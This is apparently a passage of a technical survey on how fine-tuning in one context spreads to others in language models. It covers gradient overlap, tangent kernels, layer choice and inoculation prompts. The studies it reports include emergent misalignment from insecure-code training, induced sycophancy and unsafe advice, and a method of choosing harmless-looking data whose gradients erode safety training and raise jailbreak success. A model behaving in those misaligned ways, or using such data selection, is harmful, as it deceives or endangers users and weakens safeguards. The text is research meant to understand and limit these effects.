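Developers train chat models heavily as the helpful assistant. That alone might be why behavior trained in the default persona spreads well to other contexts, and a model trained mostly as a pirate might spread behavior best from the pirate persona. The two-round experiments fit this idea, because an extra round of training with no system prompt moved other prompts closer to the default and made behavior trained afterward spread more widely. A context's influence therefore depends at least partly on training history.

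However, assistant training didn't create the whole arrangement. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which had no assistant training, on the chat version's answers. The main directions among the roles were nearly identical to those in the chat version. When they steered base models toward the assistant end, completions of "My job is to" more often described therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals. Models evidently learn a direction in pretraining that runs from strange, theatrical roles to helpful, professional ones, and assistant training puts the default persona near the helpful end.

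That concerns the positions of personas, though, and a base model has no default assistant from which behavior could spread. To test whether training frequency alone explains the assistant's influence, a developer could train one copy of a base model mainly as an assistant and another mainly as a pirate, then teach both to mention goblins under the same set of prompts. If the behavior in the second copy spread less when the prompts were further from the pirate persona, the assistant's influence would come from how often developers train it.

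## Overlap between training gradients

Text embeddings, hidden states and distance from the default persona all describe how a model represents a context. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so training in one context changes behavior in another if it changes weights that matter there. Two contexts with similar hidden states may still depend on different weights. Gradients allow a more direct comparison because they show how an output depends on the weights. The gradient of an output has one entry per weight, which measures how much the output would change if that weight increased slightly.

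### One step of training

Let f(x) be a single output for input x, such as the model's score for the word "goblin", and let g(x) be its gradient. With the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the value the developer wants, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δθ = −η (f(x) − y) g(x).

If the step is small, the output for another input x′ changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with that change:

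Δf(x′) ≈ g(x′) · Δθ = −η (f(x) − y) K(x′, x), where K(x′, x) = g(x′) · g(x).

K is the tangent kernel. The trained output itself changes by −η (f(x) − y) K(x, x). Dividing one change by the other removes the learning rate and the error:

Δf(x′) = [K(x′, x) / K(x, x)] · Δf(x).

The ratio stays the same over many steps, as long as the gradients don't change.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the output's gradient is (2, 0) in the nerdy-mentor context and (1, 1) in the helpful-assistant context. The inner product is 2 and the cosine is 0.71, whichever context comes first. Raising the mentor's output by 1 takes a weight change of (0.5, 0), which raises the assistant's output by 0.5. Raising the assistant's output by 1 takes a weight change of (0.5, 0.5), which raises the mentor's output by 1. A symmetric kernel can therefore produce asymmetric spillover, and the ratio in this example is two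 to one, the same as between the 60% and 30% in the invented grid.

The asymmetry comes from the lengths of the gradients, since

K(x′, x) / K(x, x) = cos( g(x′), g(x) ) · ‖g(x′)‖ / ‖g(x)‖.

If an output has a large gradient, small changes in the weights move it a lot. Training it therefore disturbs other outputs little, but training on other inputs moves it a lot. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) defines similarity as the influence that training on one input has on the output for another, and notes that this influence is not symmetric, although the inner product and the cosine are. *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity* (2022) gives a reason to prefer influence over comparing the outputs themselves, since a network can produce the same output for quite different reasons.

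Whether the asymmetry appears depends on what the developer holds constant. In the example above, the developer trains each context until its output has risen by 1. If the developer instead takes one step with the same learning rate and the same error, so that η times the error is 0.1, the untrained output rises by 0.2 whichever context is trained. The trained output rises by 0.4 for the mentor and by 0.2 for the assistant.

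With one training example per context, gradient lengths act only as a source effect and a target effect, so they can't explain the pair-specific asymmetries that the triangle test found in Siboni and Rostami's transfer map. Such asymmetries can arise when a context has several examples. Suppose context A has two examples with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2), context B has one with gradient (1, 0), and context C has one with gradient (1, 1). Training on a context by gradient descent finds the smallest weight change that raises each of its outputs by 1. The average output changes in the other contexts are then 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C and 0.75 from C to A, with a product of 0.75. In the reverse direction, they are 1.5 from A to C, 0.5 from C to B and 0.5 from B to A, with a product of 0.375. Source and target effects alone would make the two products equal.

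### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues prove that some spillover is unavoidable when the fine-tuning gradients overlap enough with the gradients elsewhere. Their measure of overlap considers every weight change that is a combination of the fine-tuning gradients. For each such direction v, scaled to length 1, they take the average squared change that it would cause in the outputs on the evaluation inputs. The smallest of these averages defines the tangent-space overlap γ:

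γ² = min over v of E‖J(x) v‖²,

where J(x) holds the gradients of the outputs for x. The theorem then gives a floor for spillover:

½ · E‖f₁(x) − f₀(x)‖² ≥ c · ( γ ‖r₀‖ / σ )².

Here r₀ is the list of errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, σ is the largest change in the fine-tuning outputs that a weight change of length 1 can cause, and c is the same constant for every model.

The proof has three main steps. To correct the errors, the weights must move by at least about ‖r₀‖/σ. Gradient descent keeps nearly all of that movement in the span of the fine-tuning gradients. Movement in any direction in that span changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ per unit (root mean square), so those outputs must change too. In the mentor and assistant example, training raises the mentor's output by 1, with γ = 1, σ = 2 and ‖r₀‖ = 1. The squared bracket is then 0.25, and the actual spillover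 is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, which equals the lower bound if c = ½.

The theorem assumes squared loss and gradient descent that eventually fits the examples. It also assumes that there are far fewer fine-tuning outputs than weights, and that no fine-tuning gradient is a linear combination of the others. The gradients must change slowly as the weights move, and the initial errors must be small enough that the weights stay close to their starting values.

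Developers often try to limit side effects by keeping the weights close to their original values. The theorem implies that this method has limited effect, because fitting the examples requires at least some change to the weights, and even the smallest sufficient change causes spillover if the overlap is large.

The floor becomes less useful as the number of examples grows. Each new example adds directions over which the minimum is taken, and a single direction with no effect on the evaluation inputs brings γ to zero. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,000 examples, so the floor could easily be close to zero even if the typical overlap were large. The theorem also gives no upper limit and does not distinguish a rise in goblins from any other change in the outputs.

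### Experiments on small models

To test the idea, Awasthi and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data from two populations, A and B. Each input was a sequence of five tokens, each made up of 80 numbers. The tokens in each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions A and B shared. They trained each network on 5,000 examples from both populations, fine-tuned it on a few examples from A with altered labels, and measured the change on B.

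With 32 fine-tuning examples, average spillover in a linear model rose from 0.0026 when A and B shared no directions to 0.1555 when they shared all six. In a model with one attention layer and a small network on top, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. Spillover also rose with the tangent-space overlap itself. In the attention model, a penalty on weight movement made the weights move much less, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

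These runs don't separate gradient overlap from input similarity, because populations that share more directions also have more similar inputs, and in a linear model the gradient is the input. A second experiment separates them better. Awasthi and colleagues gave A and B the same mean but spread B increasingly widely, so its points lay further from the fine-tuning examples. Spillover on B increased with distance, whereas Shepard's law would predict a decrease.

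That is good evidence against plain distance as a predictor, at least in these models. Cosine similarity between inputs would fail too, because stretching B changes the lengths of its vectors but not their angles. The target effect from the worked example explains the result. In the linear model, longer inputs have longer gradients, so the same weight change changes their outputs more.

This setup is very different from fine-tuning a chat model. The attention model outputs one number, while a language model outputs a probability for each of many thousands of tokens. Developers also don't usually train language models with squared loss, and prompts don't get "longer" in the way these inputs do. Awasthi and colleagues offer overlap as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment, but write that confirming it needs a more detailed study of real language models.

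### How one update changes other answers

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend the one-step calculation to models that output probabilities. After a step on input x with correct answer y, the log-probabilities for another input x′ change by approximately

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

G is the model's predicted probabilities for x minus the correct answer, so it shrinks as the model learns the example. K is the tangent kernel for the model's raw scores, with one entry for every pair of tokens. A converts changes in the scores for x′ into changes in log-probability, and depends only on the model's current predictions for x′.

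The term A matters for reading a grid. Suppose training raises the log-odds of "goblin" by 0.9 in three other contexts, where the rates before training were 0.1%, 10% and 50%. The new rates are about 0.25%, 21% and 71%. The kernel produced the same change in log-odds in all three, but the lowest rate rose by about 0.15 percentage points and the highest by 21. OpenAI also found similar relative increases but very different absolute ones for goblins with and without the Nerdy prompt. Predicting the cells of a grid from the kernel therefore also requires the rates before training.

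For text, the kernel compares prompt-answer pairs, so two contexts can be close for one behavior and far apart for another. A cosine between prompt embeddings can't capture this because it leaves out the answers.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the effect with handwritten digits. Training on a 4 also raises the probability that the model labels a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike to the network. Likewise, training on a 9 raises the probability that it labels a 4 as a 9. They then fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts and tracked the probability of answers outside the training data. Rephrasings of the correct answer became slightly more likely at first, then less likely. As the model learned the correct answer, G shrank, so training raised the probability of similar answers less, while the rising probability of the correct answer left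 less probability for all other answers. Random strings of words, which should have little overlap with real answers, became less likely throughout.

Ren and Sutherland found that correct answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely, even as responses to questions they didn't fit, and suggest this as one cause of hallucination. Their models also treated all answers written by ChatGPT as very similar to one another, whatever they meant. This may be related to Vetter and colleagues' finding that material on villains reliably caused misalignment only after a model had rewritten it as questions and answers.

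Spillover need not follow similarity when training also lowers the probability of bad answers. Ren and Sutherland studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They found that pushing down an already unlikely answer moves most of the lost probability to whatever was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the decomposition to a form of reinforcement learning, where the training answers change at every iteration and the effective learning rate differs from token to token. OpenAI's goblins came from reinforcement learning, so a kernel computed once before training would probably be a poorer guide there than in supervised fine-tuning.

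### Insecure code and harmful answers

Emergent misalignment is hard to explain by text similarity, since insecure code and a wish to enslave humans have almost no wording in common. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether insecure code and harmful answers have similar gradients. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from a Qwen and a Mistral model that had already become misaligned through training on insecure code. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how similar their gradients were, on average, to those of the harmful answers.

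They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Random scoring would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.604 for Qwen, a weak signal, and 0.865 for Mistral, a strong one.

However, the same analysis on the models before the insecure-code training gave 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, so nobody could have used these gradients to forecast the misalignment. The later scores might also have arisen simply because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, making the two sets' gradients differ. Scoring the code against the models' harmless answers would test this.

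The results also depended on which model computed the gradients. Fine-tuned Mistral separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.832 when the harmful answers came from Qwen. Fine-tuned Qwen had an AUC of only 0.247 with Mistral's answers, which means that secure code was usually more similar than insecure code to the harmful answers.

Gradients have done better at finding ordinary-looking data that weakens a model's safety training. Reddy and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, chosen because their gradients pointed toward harmful answers and away from safe ones, raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%. With 100 random examples it was 13%. Reddy and colleagues did the reverse. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, then trained three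 small models on the rest. An attack that adds an optimized string of tokens to a harmful request succeeded less often on all three:

| Model | All data | Filtered by a language model | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

These gradients came from a model that was smaller than any in the table and had not yet trained on the data. Since the researchers changed the data and measured the effect, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. But it concerns general resistance to attacks, and behavior probably spreads more easily between unsafe answers and ordinary instruction data than between insecure code and enslaving humans. Removing 40% of the data instead of 20% brought Llama's rate back up to 39%.

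In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) used gradients to study why training on insecure code does not cause misalignment when the user asks for the code for teaching purposes. The datasets with and without this stated purpose have the same answers and differ only in their requests. For the weights of one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gradients from examples in the same dataset were often similar, while gradients from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed. Giordani infers that the two kinds of request can push the model in opposite directions.

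This overstates the case, because Giordani subtracted the mean gradient before taking cosines. Subtracting the mean of two equal-sized groups always leaves their averages pointing in opposite directions, even when the original gradients nearly coincide, as with the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) earlier. So the result shows that the framing changes the gradient consistently, but the two datasets may still push the model mostly in the same direction.

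### Side effects of editing facts

Researchers have tested gradient similarity most directly in knowledge editing, which edits a model's weights to change a single fact. For example, if an edit makes the model say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a Syrian citizen, it should also change the language the model says he speaks, but not his date of birth. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects.

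In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts' probabilities with how well an edit to one fact carried over to the other. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, the correlation was as high as 0.85. Gradient similarity also helped explain some odd errors. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of the statement and its negation were very similar. Between Chinese and English, gradient similarity was close to zero and edits carried over poorly.

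But Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that an edit should have left alone, which are the closest case to unwanted spillover. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for five editing methods on GPT-J. For most methods, more of the wanted changes occurred when facts moved together more strongly in weight space, but the measure of this movement was only weakly related to damage. Damage was more common when many of the facts to be preserved lay close together in the model's internal representation.

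*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients with hidden states as predictors of how much editing one fact changes a model's output on another. It tested 1,000 pairs of facts, related or not, in each of three models. The rank correlation between gradient cosine and the change in output ranged from 0.31 to 0.69 across models, editing methods and two measures of change. With the cosine of hidden states at a single middle layer, the correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. The paper's layer-by-layer analysis gives lower hidden-state correlations for Llama 3, from 0.62 to 0.71, but these are still higher than the gradient correlations for that model.

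Hidden states are probably not the better predictor in general, since the first-order calculation is about gradients. This comparison probably favors them for two reasons. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT change only a few feed-forward layers, so a gradient over the whole model includes many weights that the edit never touches. The gradient score was also a cosine, which ignores gradient length, although the size of a change depends on it. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes more of the model, so the gap could narrow or reverse there.

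### Hidden states inside the gradient

Gradient overlap and hidden-state overlap are closely related. Suppose a layer multiplies its incoming activations a by a weight matrix W, and let δ be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the result. The gradient for W is then the matrix δaᵀ. For two inputs, the inner product of these matrices is

(a · a′) × (δ · δ′).

The first factor is the overlap of the hidden activations, and the second is the overlap in how the layer's result affects the output. The full kernel adds up such products over all layers and, for text, over all pairs of token positions.

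If the activations are the vectors from the cosine example, (4, 3) for the mentor and (3, 4) for the assistant, their inner product is 24 and their cosine is 0.96. If δ is (1, 0) in both contexts, the layer adds 24 to the kernel. If δ is instead (1, 0) in one context and (0, 1) in the other, the layer adds nothing, so training in one context has no effect on the other through these weights, however similar the hidden states are.

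Hidden-state cosine should therefore work best when the δ factor varies little between contexts. Kim and Choi measured the probability of the same animal's name in every context, so δ probably varied little there. The same should hold fairly well for mentions of goblins under different prompts. When the trained and tested behaviors differ, as with insecure code and harmful advice, δ may vary more, and hidden-state cosine measures only the other factor in the product.

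Gradients have the opposite weakness because they describe how the weights would change but not which internal features the change would strengthen. This may be why Nadaf could remove the persona subspace from the gradient with almost no effect on misalignment, even though a forecast from the whole first step, also computed as an inner product of gradients, worked fairly well.

### Cost and long training

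A full gradient takes up as much space as the model. For Llama 3 8B, Baser and colleagues give its size as 32 gigabytes per fact, compared with about 16 kilobytes for a hidden state. Storing a gradient for each of Tulu 3's 939,343 examples would take about 30 million gigabytes. Computing similarity from hidden states was also 2.74 times faster than computing it from gradients and used about a third of the memory.

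Reddy and colleagues avoid most of this computation and storage. They compute gradients only for the last four blocks of layers and compress each layer's gradient with random projections, which preserve inner products on average. After a further approximation, each layer's gradient is stored as 64 numbers. Using a model with 0.6 billion parameters, they processed all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 processors. For a training–evaluation grid, storage is hardly an obstacle even without compression. Fifteen average gradients from a model with 4 billion parameters, one per prompt, would fit in 240 gigabytes.

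The more serious problem is that the calculation is exact only for very small steps. As the weights move, the gradients change, and a kernel computed before training becomes out of date. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, study how far a fine-tuned model can depart from its linear approximation,

f₀(x) + g₀(x) · (θ − θ₀),

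where g₀ is the gradient before fine-tuning. They add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to squared loss. Their limit on how far the weights move is proportional to training time t without the penalty and to (1 − e^(−λt))/λ with it. At t = 10, these factors are 10 and, for λ = 1, about 1. The penalty therefore keeps the approximation more accurate, but their limit on its error still grows with training time, and too strong a penalty leaves the model worse at its task. They also point to earlier work by Malladi and colleagues, in which some fine-tuning runs did not behave linearly even approximately.

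The jump in Mistral's AUC after the insecure-code training suggests that gradient similarities can change a great deal in the case people most want to predict. Some of that change may come from the error term G, since Reddy and colleagues used loss gradients, which include G.

Instead of a constant kernel, Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. That would be enough to rank the targets within a row, even if the predicted sizes were wrong. When this assumption also fails, a developer could recompute the gradients at several points during training and add up the predicted changes, but this requires the training run that the forecast was supposed to replace.

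## Learning strength, trained layers and the kind of behavior

Unlike the tangent kernel, text embeddings and distance from the default persona give two contexts the same similarity score regardless of which behavior is trained or how. Experiments that vary the training while keeping the contexts fixed suggest that such a score alone can't fully predict how a behavior spreads.

### Rates on a line

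Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to behave badly in one subject, then tested them in others. For unsafe advice, they trained on medical questions or extreme sports and also tested on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY repairs and social advice. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions and also tested on finance, security and sports. They repeated the training with many settings, including learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so some models learned the behavior thoroughly and others hardly at all.

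To compare the rates in two subjects, they applied a probit transform. It replaces a rate with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. On this scale, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a straight line:

probit(rate elsewhere) = α + β · probit(rate in the training subject).

Suppose α = −0.5 and β = 0.5. A model that misbehaves 50% of the time in the training subject then misbehaves 31% of the time in the other subject. If the rate in the training subject is 84%, the rate in the other is 50%, and if it is 98%, the other is 69%. Narrowness is 19, 34 and 29 points in these three cases, although the two subjects are the same. So a difference in narrowness between two source contexts may only mean that the model learned the behavior better in one of them. A similarity score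 could at best predict α and β.

For 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted to all five models had an R² of at least 0.9, meaning that it accounted for at least 90% of the variation. A high R² is partly to be expected, because the runs range from almost no learning to nearly complete learning, and both rates rise as learning increases. A harder test is to fit the line on four models and predict the fifth. The median R² was then 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the fifth model's average. A line fitted to some models can therefore give a rough forecast for another, but not a precise one.

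Most training choices moved a model along its line without changing the slope. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slope varied by at most 0.13 across settings of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and by at most 0.13 between ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small addition to each weight matrix. These methods reduced spillover mainly by weakening the trained behavior. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-32B trained on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. On the paper's largest sets of test questions, when one run fitted the training data better than another, it scored at most about 4 points higher out of 100 on alignment or harmlessness.

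The measured rates also depend heavily on what counts as misbehavior. When Mukherjee and colleagues rescored 547,156 answers about medicine and DIY with the stricter rubric from the original work on emergent misalignment, the share classed as bad fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. The slope from medical advice to DIY varied less, from 0.56 to 0.70 across three scoring methods.

### Medical advice and extreme sports

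The researchers trained models on unsafe advice about both medicine and extreme sports, so they could measure transfer in both directions. The two subjects look close by at least one measure, since *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that datasets of medical, sports and financial advice cluster together, generally far from insecure code.

In OLMo-3-7B, the slope was 0.82 from medicine to sports but only 0.16 from sports to medicine. If training raises the rate in the training subject from 50% to 98%, and the rate in the other subject starts at 16%, that second rate rises to 74% with a slope of 0.82 but only to 25% with a slope of 0.16.

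OLMo is an outlier, however. The slope from sports to medicine was between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four models, so a fivefold difference between directions is probably not typical. Unsafe advice was trained in only two subjects, so the triangle test can't show whether the difference is specific to that pair.

For sycophancy, the slopes between legal and medical advice were close to 1 in both directions. Transfer between two subjects can therefore be nearly symmetric for one behavior and asymmetric for another, which is hard to explain with a single similarity score for the pair.

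### Early and late layers

The slope did depend on which layers were trained. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. For unsafe advice, the slope was lower with the last three layers than with the first three in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. It mostly declined steadily as the trained layers moved from first to last. For transfer from medicine to sports in OLMo, the slope was 1.15 with the first three layers, 0.82 with all layers and 0.69 with the last three.

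If α stays the same, a lower slope β reduces the rate elsewhere only when the rate in the training subject is above 50%, and raises it when that rate is below 50%. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of runs in which early-layer and late-layer training had produced nearly the same rate in the training subject. Late-layer training gave a lower rate elsewhere in 63% of all 1,450 comparisons, with a median difference of only 2 points. In the 376 comparisons where the rate in the training subject was at least 50%, late-layer training gave a lower rate elsewhere 94% of the time, with a median difference of 28 points. This is a large effect for a developer who wants a model to learn a behavior well but keep it to one subject, though most of these runs used Qwen2.5-14B.

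One possible reason is that the tangent kernel is a sum over layers, so freezing a layer removes its term. Suppose early layers contribute 8 to K(x, x) and 6 to K(x′, x), while late layers contribute 8 and 2. If only the early layers train, the output for x′ changes by 6/8 = 0.75 times as much as the output for x. If only the late layers train, the ratio is 2/8 = 0.25, and if all of them train, it is 8/16 = 0.5. These ratios are in the same order as the OLMo slopes, but nobody computed kernels in this experiment, and Mukherjee and colleagues leave the cause open.

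They tested whether some layers hold more general features by steering the original Qwen2.5-14B toward unsafe medical advice at one layer at a time. Steering in the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layer where steering most easily produces a behavior is therefore not necessarily the layer where training spreads it most. This fits Nadaf's finding that removing a persona subspace from the gradient barely reduced misalignment.

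The pattern also appears outside unsafe advice. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training early layers again gave steeper slopes, both on other kinds of text and in other languages. They scored the answers by word overlap with reference answers, so errors by a judge model can't explain the result.

### Unsafe advice and sycophancy

Sycophancy, by contrast, was about as common in other subjects as in the training subject, whether the researchers trained the first three layers or the last three. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily than unsafe advice.

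The prompts may partly explain this. In the published examples of sycophancy training, the user gives a name and states a mistaken belief, such as that people with high blood sugar can lower their insulin dose without seeing a doctor. If the test questions have the same form, the stated belief that the model was trained to agree with is a cue present in every subject. The examples for unsafe advice have no fixed form, and the researchers generated the test questions on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social advice separately from the training data.

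Differences in how the researchers made the test sets can't be the whole explanation. The medical and sports questions for unsafe advice came from the same earlier study, but transfer between them was still incomplete in OLMo. A cleaner comparison would train both behaviors on the same medical questions and test both on the same sports questions. If sycophancy still spread almost completely, the difference would have to come from the answers.

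The most useful layer for measuring similarity also seems to depend on the behavior. Kwon and colleagues found that hidden states near the output best predicted the return of capital letters, while earlier layers did better for misalignment.

### Surprising words

Spillover also depends on how unexpected the training example is to the model. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) taught language models one short text at a time and looked for its effects in other contexts. The 1,320 texts ranged from true facts to randomly ordered words, and each ended in one of twelve keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "haggis". After learning a text that associated joy with the color vermilion, a model also gave "vermilion" as the color of sand, polluted water and human skin.

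They called this priming, and measured it by how many times more likely the keyword became after a set of prompts on the same theme:

priming = average over prompts of [ P_after(keyword) / P_before(keyword) ].

Of eight measurements made before training, the keyword's probability in its own text was the best predictor of priming. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand spread to other prompts, and more likely ones hardly did. The pattern held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, and also among the 110 texts that shared a keyword. Those texts had the same test prompts, so the result isn't just an effect of some words being rare in those prompts to begin with.

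Similarity still affected which prompts the keyword spread to. A color learned from one text spread mostly to other prompts about colors, and much less to prompts about jobs or countries. But two texts about the same color could differ greatly in how far it spread, which a similarity score based on the subject would not capture.

Sun and colleagues tested whether surprise causes priming by rewriting the 48 texts with the strongest priming so that intermediate ideas led up to the keyword, which made the keyword much more likely before training. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, while PaLM-2 still learned the original text. Rewriting also changes other things, but plain rephrasing reduced priming less, so the lower surprise probably explains part of the drop.

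Sun and colleagues describe the mechanism linking surprise to priming as unresolved. One possible explanation is that a surprising word takes more training to learn. In PaLM-2, priming did rise along with memorization over the first few steps, but in Gemma and Llama the two were not coupled in this way. The size of the first step doesn't explain the link either. In Ren and Sutherland's calculation, the push toward the correct word is proportional to one minus its current probability, so it is nearly the same for a one-in-a-thousand word (0.999) and a one-in-a-hundred-thousand word (0.99999).

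A model's learning of a text is at least partly separable from priming, in which the text affects the model's responses to other prompts. In PaLM-2, discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes reduced priming by a median of 96% and left memorization largely intact. In the persona experiments, by contrast, weight decay reduced spillover mostly by reducing learning.

How surprising the training answers are to the model also matters for inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for them. Some of the training answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, which made them less surprising to it, and others came from Qwen3-32B. Under the training prompt, 11.6% of the model's later answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen3-32B's.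 Training on a model's own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

### Which questions become misaligned

Emergent misalignment varies across questions. After training on insecure code, the average harmlessness score of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from 97 to 80 out of 100 on a question about making a quick buck, but only from 99.9 to 99.0 on one about guests for a dinner party. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such differences can be predicted from a model's hidden states before fine-tuning.

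They recorded the hidden state for each test question before training, measured its squared component along each of 150 random directions, and fitted a regression to predict the harmlessness scores after training from these measurements. On questions left out of the fit, R² was between 0.22 and 0.52. The typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 points from predicting the average score for every question. Hidden states from the base model, which had no assistant training, predicted the scores about as well as those from the chat model.

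Unlike a similarity score, the regression never compares a test question with the training data, and it needs scores from a fine-tuned model before it can predict anything. It may mostly pick out topics that invite harmful answers. The researchers point out that those topics can't be the whole explanation, because harmful datasets don't all produce the same pattern of scores.

Another of their measures does compare the training prompts with the test questions. They found the 128 main directions among the training prompts' hidden states, then calculated how much of each test question's hidden state lay within them. Hidden states with more overlap later moved more like those of the training prompts. At the last token, this relationship had an average R² of 0.84 in layer 32 but only 0.26 in the final layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for random directions. Overlap predicts how a hidden state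 will move, at least in the middle of the model, but whether that movement makes the answer harmful depends on what the model learned from the training answers.

### The same code for a different reason

In the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues, models did not show broad misalignment in ordinary tests when users in the training data openly asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. This training data covered the same subject and contained exactly the same answers as the data that did cause misalignment.

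A small change to a system prompt can make a similar difference. Tan and colleagues wrote an inoculation prompt that described a model whose code often contained a subtle error. For comparison, they wrote a very similar prompt that replaced the remark about errors with one that users often ask for code. Only the prompt that mentioned errors prevented emergent misalignment. Both prompts were about writing code and described the model as otherwise helpful and honest, so an encoder would probably place them close together.

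Weak learning doesn't explain why inoculation works. Models inoculated with a prompt about being malicious and evil still wrote insecure code without the prompt, but they rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions. The high rate in the training subject and low rate elsewhere mean that the prompt changed the probit line itself. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the teaching data behaved much like inoculated ones, and they suggest that the stated purpose is a form of inoculation.

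The teaching control has exceptions. The prompt about class materials that brought misalignment back in GPT-4.1 said that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Dubiński and colleagues found almost no misalignment under the same prompt in models trained on secure code, so training on the insecure answers was responsible. In GPT-4.1, the stated purpose seems to have confined the misalignment to similar requests rather than prevented it. In Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, the teaching version produced at least as much misalignment as the original, so an implied intent apparently changes how far behavior spreads only in some models.

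### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar means little until one says in what respect. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) quotes his remark that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled". Any two things share endlessly many properties and differ in endlessly many others. If someone says that John is like Bill and then adds that both are keen chess players, the listener learns how they are alike only from the second statement.

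In an inoculation experiment, GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also gave misaligned answers under "You are a direct, honest assistant". Neither the original model nor a model trained on secure code did. The two prompts have nearly opposite meanings but nearly the same form, since each is one sentence describing the assistant's character. Whether they count as similar depends on whether the fine-tuned model responds to their meaning or their form, which can't be determined from the prompts alone.

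Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is flexible but deny that it is arbitrary. They argue that the process of comparing two things determines the respects in which people judge them similar. People look for parts that correspond, and the properties they consider depend on the pair. In an example borrowed from Benny Shanon, each aunt looking at a newborn nephew sees the features of a different ancestor, because each compares him with a different person.

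Similarity judgments also depend on the other items in view. In an experiment by Tversky, people chose the country most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Poland made it natural to group the countries by political system, and Norway made it natural to group them by geography. One could predict the change from how other people had sorted the same countries.

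Medin and colleagues also think that Goodman overlooks how similarity combines many properties. Knowing only that John and Bill both play chess supports few other conclusions about them, but if they are alike in many ways, something newly learned about John is more likely to be true of Bill. This is a good reason to keep similarity in a theory of how people generalize. The point helps less with fine-tuning, where the training data may contain no example of the target context and nothing aligns the two contexts.

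### What fixes the respects in fine-tuning

Similarity between contexts can depend on the model's earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish under the prompt "You are Bob" and in capital letters under "You are Alice". When they then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish answers, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation prompt against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak it. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. "You are Bob" contains no reference to Spanish, so no comparison of texts could have predicted this, but a measure based on the model's hidden states or gradients might detect it.

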